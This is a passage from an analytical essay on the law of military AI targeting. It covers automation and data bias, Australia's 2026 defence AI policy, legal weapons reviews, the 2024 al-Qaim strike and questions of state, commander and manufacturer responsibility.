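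Adding more approvals helps less when the approvers rely on the same evidence. The Cove's article suggests that a second authority should approve AI-recommended strikes above a certain level of risk. If the first officer catches 90% of 1,000 wrong recommendations, 100 remain. A second officer who works from separate evidence and also catches 90% would let 10 through, but one who looks at the same screen and agrees with whatever the first has approved would let through all 100. Sanders's layers have the same weakness wherever several of them rely on one set of test results or one database.

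Earlier controls also cannot replace judgments that depend on what is happening at the time, such as what destroying the warehouse would contribute today. By Sanders's own condition, people may have to make these judgments, which suffer most when an officer is rushed. When speed turns approval into a formality, the state has in effect delegated them to software without the prior decision to delegate that Sanders requires. Dorsey and Bo's objection therefore shows that decision support needs the system of control as much as autonomous weapons do, but it does not refute that system. A practical doubt remains, because the commanders who want faster strikes are often the people who would have to set the caps.

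### Bias in people and in data

Cooper, Copeland and Sanders treat automation bias as an operational risk that a machine's reliability can help create. An officer whose tool has been right in the last hundred cases has little reason to expect an error in the next one, and little practice in spotting it. They consider the risk greater when one person controls several systems at once. They propose teaching operators about the danger and using procedures that counter it when they work with the machine.

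The chapter also explains that neural networks, which learn statistical patterns from large numbers of examples, will reproduce any bias in the labels people attach to those examples. The authors doubt that public civilian datasets are suitable for military use, and suggest that states consider creating their own, with appropriate labels for military features and with testing and certification.

Bruun and Bo are more concerned with who is in the data. In the ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), they warn that a system may be biased if its training data over- or under-represent certain ages, dialects, genders or skin colours. Good labels would not solve this problem, because a dataset could label every rifle correctly and still contain so few pictures of local farmers that the software mistakes their tools for weapons.

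The title of Sanders's 2023 conference paper with Davern and Montazzoli presents AI as a possible remedy for cognitive bias. This is plausible because software could prompt an officer to look for evidence against a target before approving it. But the prompt would help only if the officer did not come to treat it as a formality.

Guests on Sanders's podcast, Law and the Future of War, have covered both sides of the subject. In *Drone visual, labels and cognitive bias in targeting operations*, she interviews Shiri Krebs, a legal scholar at Deakin University who studies how people interpret drone footage and other data. According to the episode's introduction, combining feeds from many remote sensors can entrench cultural and cognitive biases, and the labels put on those feeds affect later investigations into civilian deaths.

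That last point is a problem for the ninth stage of the system of control. Investigators who watch footage that analysts have already labelled as showing fighters may repeat the original mistake and pass the wrong lesson back to the earlier stages.

Sanders's interview with Hitoshi Nasu, also on Law and the Future of War, covers the possible benefits of AI for targeting and what regulation of autonomous weapons can realistically achieve. Sanders is the interviewer in both this episode and the one with Krebs, and the views her guests express are their own. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) note that supporters of these systems promise more accurate operations and better compliance with IHL.

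### Australia's 2026 policy

In her 2024 essay, Sanders called the system of control a scaffold and said that Australia now had to specify the standards a machine must meet, how the checks at different stages fit together, and which legal judgments a machine may make. The Australian Department of Defence's AI policy, published in March 2026, makes the most progress on how the checks fit together.

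The policy requires an "Accountable Officer" for each AI capability at every stage of its life. That officer must document and accept the technology's risks, limitations and controls, and communicate them before handing responsibility to the next officer. This requirement addresses Sanders's worry that everyone will leave legal compliance to someone else. If the military follows the rule, a finding that software fails in farming districts should reach the people who decide where to use it.

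The department gives capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities as examples of Accountable Officers. These officials look after equipment and do not normally approve strikes. A commander who approves a strike is covered by the more general rule that all officials are accountable for their own contributions.

The policy does much less to set standards. It requires AI to perform reliably in "well-defined use cases", but does not specify how reliably, or how a military should measure reliability for targeting. Accountable Officers must make sure users receive training in proportion to the risk. But the policy never mentions automation bias, and its principle on bias deals with how engineers design the technology.

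The policy also does not list judgments that must remain with people. The department calls human judgment central to lawful use and says that people will always be accountable, but it does not require a person to approve every strike. Accountable Officers choose a "control model", and the examples range from direct human oversight to machines working with other machines. The policy is therefore compatible with Sanders's view that a strike may be lawful without human intervention after deployment, but it does not meet the condition she attached.

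The department plans to meet its obligations by adjusting existing governance or creating new mechanisms where necessary. Its Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre is to monitor compliance. Sanders warned about relying on existing processes without dedicated resources, so much depends on what the centre does in practice. In 2024 she, Sam Hartridge and Rain Liivoja wrote a workshop report for the University of Queensland on assurance for military systems that incorporate AI. The 2024 chapter explains that assurance means testing whether rules and controls work in practice.

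The Cove's article describes a situation in which the missing standards would matter. An Australian commander receives a recommendation, with a confidence of 0.94, from a model that an allied country supplied. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The commander asks whether they are working to the partner's standard or Australia's, and has no written procedure to consult.

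This scenario is also difficult for the system of control, because much of the design and testing took place in another country. Australia can still decide where its forces may use the tool and how to train them, but it may not know what the 0.94 means or where the partner tested the tool.

The Cove's article proposes that the Australian military publish a table of standards covering five phases of targeting, three speeds of decision and three roles for AI. It leaves the military to fill in the standards for the 45 resulting combinations.

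## Who answers for an unlawful strike when AI was involved?

In their 2021 essay on autonomous weapons, Sanders and Copeland consider the responsibility of the state that fields a weapon, the individuals who use it and the companies that make it. Different law applies to each. A state can owe compensation for an unlawful strike even if nobody committed a crime. A court can normally convict a person only on proof of a guilty mind. The law on manufacturers is unsettled.

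### The state

Under Additional Protocol I, a state must review new weapons, train its forces in IHL, provide commanders with legal advisers and repress serious violations, which requires investigating them. Article 91 of the protocol and Article 3 of the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare also require the state to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. They make the state responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, so it cannot avoid responsibility by blaming software its officers chose to use. But a civilian's death does not by itself prove a violation, because IHL permits some incidental harm.

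Enforcing these duties is difficult. Sanders and Copeland note that states rarely consider using the fact-finding commission that Article 90 provides for. They suggest that such a commission could examine how a state reviewed the weapon and what the review found. Bérénice Boutin of the Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, observes that state responsibility for military AI has received relatively little study. Boutin adds that most of the debate has concerned autonomous weapons rather than other military uses of AI.

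### What a legal review has to decide

A traditional review assumes a person will operate the weapon. In their 2020 essay, Sanders and Copeland compare two uses of the same heavy machine gun. If a soldier fires it, reviewers ask whether the gun has unlawful effects, such as unnecessary suffering, and presume the soldier will obey the rules on targets. If the gun is part of an autonomous system defending a position, reviewers must also assess whether the system can tell civilians from fighters and spare wounded or surrendering fighters.

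The essay's six questions follow from this difference. The state has to decide when to conduct the review, which components to examine, how to assess the AI, which legal rules govern the expected use, what standard of compliance to apply, and which functions to prohibit or restrict.

Sanders and Copeland think a single review before purchase is not enough for an autonomous weapon, because its software and surroundings can change. They suggest a matrix that records, for each legal rule, what data the system needs and how light, distance and terrain affect its performance. In their example, a drone can recognise a military objective to the required standard from 300 metres, but only from 30 metres through smoke or cloud. The reviewers would recommend restricting the drone's use in smoke, and the military would then need a way to enforce this. Sanders and Copeland discuss these reviews further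 in a 2022 article with Liivoja, "The utility of weapons reviews in addressing concerns raised by autonomous weapon systems".

The duty to review is less certain for software that only recommends targets. Article 36 covers "a new weapon, means or method of warfare", and a government could argue that a program for sorting drone footage is none of these. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Liivoja warn against reading Article 36 too narrowly. They point to Copeland's "functional approach", in which reviewers ask whether international law regulates what the system does. This approach would cover most targeting software, because recommending a target helps meet the duty to verify it. The essay also previews good practices that Goussac and Liivoja were developing with Sanders and others.

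Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, find another legal basis for reviews in Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which commits states to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. They argue that a state fails to take a reasonable step to prevent violations if it fields military AI without assessing whether its forces can use it lawfully. Common Article 1 is not limited to weapons or to the period before use, and unlike Article 36, it binds the United States and Israel. However, it does not mention reviews, so a state could claim that its ordinary testing was enough.

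Goussac and Liivoja call legal reviews "essential but insufficient". Suppliers keep updating AI after a military has accepted it, and it is unclear how big a change must be to require another review. Suppliers also hold much of the information reviewers need. More fundamentally, reviewers apply standards but cannot set them for all states. Two allies could review the same targeting program, demand different error rates and reach opposite conclusions.

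### Records and the 2024 strikes in Iraq

Investigators also need to know what the software did. Sanders and Copeland explain that some neural networks are "black boxes" whose actions nobody can trace, while others let engineers map how inputs lead to decisions. They say a state must assess what records a system can create, and ask whether those records must support a criminal investigation or only show who activated the system.

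A log of who approved a strike might be enough to show who was responsible for starting it. A criminal investigation of a strike that relied on decision support would need much more, including the software version, the age of the data, the recommendation on the screen and the checks the officer made.

American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria on the night of 2–3 February 2024. One strike hit a parked car in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing nearby. The Independent and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, jointly investigated the strike. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that this was apparently the first time the US military had accepted that it had killed a civilian in an AI-assisted strike.

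American officials acknowledged the use of AI and the death separately. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), told Bloomberg that machine-learning algorithms had helped identify the night's targets. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi. According to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), a report in late 2024 found it "more likely than not" that the strike had caused two civilian deaths, but a Defense Department report in July 2025 confirmed only one. The family received a condolence letter, dated January 2025, that did not describe the circumstances of the strike.

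No official said that AI had helped select the car. When the investigators asked, CENTCOM first replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". It then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described.

Both answers could be true if the strike's records contained nothing about software, although Airwars treats them as an apparent contradiction. Airwars has examined hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and says that in them the military has not investigated the technology used to select targets. Moore's statement makes it plausible that AI played a part in al-Rawi's death, but nobody has established that it did.

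Jessica Dorsey told The Independent that CENTCOM's answer implied that the military was not recording its targeting assessments. Her conclusion may be too strong, because CENTCOM also said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or the collateral damage estimate, so it presumably had some evidence of both. It seems safer to conclude that CENTCOM could check what people had done, and that its records may have been good enough to identify who ordered the strike, but not to investigate what the software had contributed.

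Better records look feasible. Moore was describing Project Maven, an image-recognition programme that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now runs. Airwars reports that the agency has created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. If that disclosure stayed with the intelligence through to the strike file, the military could at least say whether AI had been involved.

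Al-Rawi's brother says the family received no compensation from the US military. Without a fuller record, outsiders can't easily tell whether the strike was a violation, for which the United States could owe compensation, or a lawful attack that caused incidental harm.

### What a commander has to know

Sanders and Copeland imagine a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon designed to recognise the signs of civilian status, knowing that it cannot do so in that environment. The weapon kills civilians. Sanders and Copeland leave open whether the commander has the mental element that Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires for the war crime of wilful killing.

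They give the default requirement as "intent or knowledge", but the Statute requires "intent and knowledge", as Chatham House notes. The difference matters less than it might seem because, under Article 30, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2014, ICC appeal judges interpreted those words as virtual certainty in the case of Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. The table applies this to a commander who fields a faulty system.

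| The commander's state of mind | Legal term | Enough under Article 30? |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the system to kill civilians | Direct intent | Yes |
| Is virtually certain that it will kill civilians | Knowledge | Yes |
| Knows that it may well kill civilians and accepts the risk | Recklessness | Generally no |
| Does not realise the danger, but should have | Negligence | No |

The answer to Sanders and Copeland's question therefore depends on what the commander expects. If the weapon attacks people in a crowded market and cannot distinguish civilians, it is virtually certain to kill some, and a commander who knows this probably meets the test. If the same weapon is used on a road that civilians rarely use, the commander knows only that some may die. Using it with that knowledge is reckless, but recklessness normally does not meet the test.

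Wilful killing may also be the wrong charge for an air strike, because the crime mainly covers killing people who are in the enemy's hands. Prosecutors could instead charge the commander with intentionally attacking civilians or with launching a clearly excessive attack. In Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, so a commander could have been convicted there without meeting the ICC's default test.

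Error rates make it harder to decide what a commander knew. Suppose a commander approves 500 strikes on a tool's advice, and each has an independent 1% chance of killing a civilian whom the tool mistook for a fighter. The commander can reasonably expect any given strike to be correct, but the chance of at least one such mistake across all 500 is over 99%. If that near-certainty counted as knowledge, almost anyone who ran a long air campaign would have it, with or without AI. A court would more likely ask what the commander knew about the particular attack.

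The commander's position is much worse if most of the tool's flags are wrong, as in the hypothetical city where eleven in twelve flagged people were civilians. A commander who knew this and ordered attacks on everyone flagged could hardly deny knowing that civilians would die. With decision support, though, an officer usually reviews the flag before a strike. The commander can claim to have expected the officer to catch the errors, and the officer can say that nobody told them about the errors. The commander may have been reckless and the officer careless without either having the knowledge that Article 30 requires.

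Article 28 of the Statute goes further by making military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their control if they should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures. But someone under their command must have committed a crime, and an officer who honestly trusted the tool may not have.

Using Gaza as a case study, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) argue in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that decision-support systems are creating an accountability "chasm". They want judges to adapt command responsibility and accessory liability, which covers people who help others commit crimes. They prefer this to strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Chatham House similarly thinks the gravity of international crimes weighs against convicting people without fault. However, Article 22 of the Rome Statute limits judges' freedom to adapt the law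 by requiring them to interpret crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy.

National law can punish lower degrees of fault, and armed forces can discipline officers for neglecting their duties. These options matter for the strikes in al-Qaim and Minab because the United States, Iraq and Iran are not members of the ICC.

### Designers, testers and users

Sanders and Copeland observe that different people may design, program, test, train and deploy an algorithm, and authorise what it does. Critics had already complained that the "kill chain" in aerial bombing diluted individual responsibility. Sanders and Copeland think autonomous systems spread responsibility further, partly because some contributors do not know how or when others will use their work.

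Suppose an engineer trains the warehouse program mostly on images of military bases. A tester finds that it confuses grain trucks with rocket carriers, but an official leaves the finding out of a summary for commanders. An officer then approves a strike on a grain store. The tester did the job properly, but the engineer, the official and the officer may all have been careless. None of them knew the strike would hit a civilian building, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove intent and knowledge against any of them.

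Marta Bo (2025), in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, argues that mistakes with autonomous weapons are likely to result from a series of linked errors by people and machines. She would therefore treat accountability as a problem of the whole system of people and technology. This describes the grain-store case well and supports holding the state responsible, since it bought the program, employed the officials and ordered the strike. But a criminal court would still have to decide what each defendant knew.

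In 2024 Sanders, Rosie Cavdarski and Liivoja published "Responsibility for military autonomous systems", which the University of Queensland lists as a workshop report. Workshop reports include participants' views as well as the authors', so the 2021 essay is a better guide to Sanders's own position.

### The manufacturer

Sanders and Copeland doubt that ordinary civil law can fill the gap. They say it is unclear whether negligence applies in armed conflict, to whom it would apply, and what role product liability would play. A developer may have finished work years before an attack without knowing how a military would use the product. They also note that in recent cases involving autonomous vehicles, responsibility generally passed to the human controller where there was one. Decision support leaves the final decision to a person, so its makers might escape liability even more easily than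 the makers of autonomous weapons. But an officer may have no way of discovering a design flaw, such as an undisclosed ethnic or gender bias in how the system identifies people.

An American case supports their doubts about negligence. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes, whose crew relied on the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Relatives of some victims sued the US government and companies that helped make Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). It held that in wartime nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom authorised force is directed, though courts elsewhere may disagree.

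Brendan Walker-Munro, who worked in the same Queensland research group as Sanders, has written about strict liability for manufacturers and argued for civil liability for autonomous military systems in Australia, according to the University of Queensland's *Research Papers*. The case against criminal liability without fault does not rule out civil liability, which can compensate victims without convicting anyone of a war crime.

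Writers in 2026 have also asked whether suppliers could be criminally complicit in war crimes, including in *Contemporary accomplices?*, an ICRC essay about providers of AI targeting systems. The ICC cannot try a company because the states that negotiated the Rome Statute rejected a proposal to allow this, as *Of Code and Consequence* recounts. Executives and engineers can still face trial as individuals.

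One precedent is the Zyklon B case of 1946. A British military court convicted two executives whose firm had supplied poison gas to concentration camps, because they knew the SS was using it to kill people. The court acquitted a technician who had no influence over the supply.

The Rome Statute is stricter about motive. Under Article 25(3)(c), a person who helps with a crime, for instance by providing the means, must act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A supplier that wants only to sell software would probably not meet this test. Article 25(3)(d) also covers people who knowingly contribute to a group's crime, but prosecutors would have to prove that the group intended to commit it. Complicity is therefore a plausible charge if a military deliberately attacks civilians and the supplier knows it, but much less so if officers trust a bad recommendation.

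A supplier may know more the longer it stays involved. Laura Bruun and Bo explain in SIPRI's *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026) that suppliers will need to constantly monitor and update many AI products during use. An engineer who receives reports of mistaken strikes and keeps the system running knows far more than one who delivered the system years earlier. Close involvement may also expose suppliers to attack. Bruun and Bo note that Iran struck Amazon Web Services data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in 2026, which raises the question of when companies that support military AI become lawful targets.

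Some suppliers restrict how customers may use their products. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) warns that the limits on AI-enabled force increasingly depend on company policies, which companies can revise. States can also press suppliers to relax these policies. The Independent reported that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

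Sanders and Copeland also ask what responsibility a company bears if it exports a weapon to a state that relies on the company's assurances that the weapon complies with the law. The state keeps its own duties regardless of what the company owes. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, warn that efforts to make military AI "lawful by design" could lead states to rely too heavily on industry. A state that accepted a company's assurances without checking them would have trouble showing that it had reviewed the system at all.

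### State practice and the new UN talks

In 2021, Sanders and Copeland expected that, without a binding treaty, state practice in interpreting the existing rules would for a time shape how IHL adjusted to autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for these weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reported that experts have two years to draw up a text. Governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. State practice will therefore remain important at least until the experts finish.

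The decision concerns autonomous weapons, so software that only recommends targets appears to fall outside it. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) treats autonomous weapons and decision support as separate applications of military AI. The drafters could still define autonomous weapons broadly enough to include systems in which human approval is a formality. Article 36, a campaign group that shares its name with the treaty provision, wants dedicated rules for software that recommends targets. Its *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* calls on states to stop using software for this purpose until those rules exist.

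The law on decision support will probably keep developing mainly through what states do and say. Much of this is secret, but Goussac and Liivoja argue that states could explain how, when and against which standards they review military AI without disclosing the results. In 2023 Sanders, Cavdarski and Liivoja produced two versions of a report collecting governments' public statements to the UN's expert group about legal reviews of autonomous weapons.
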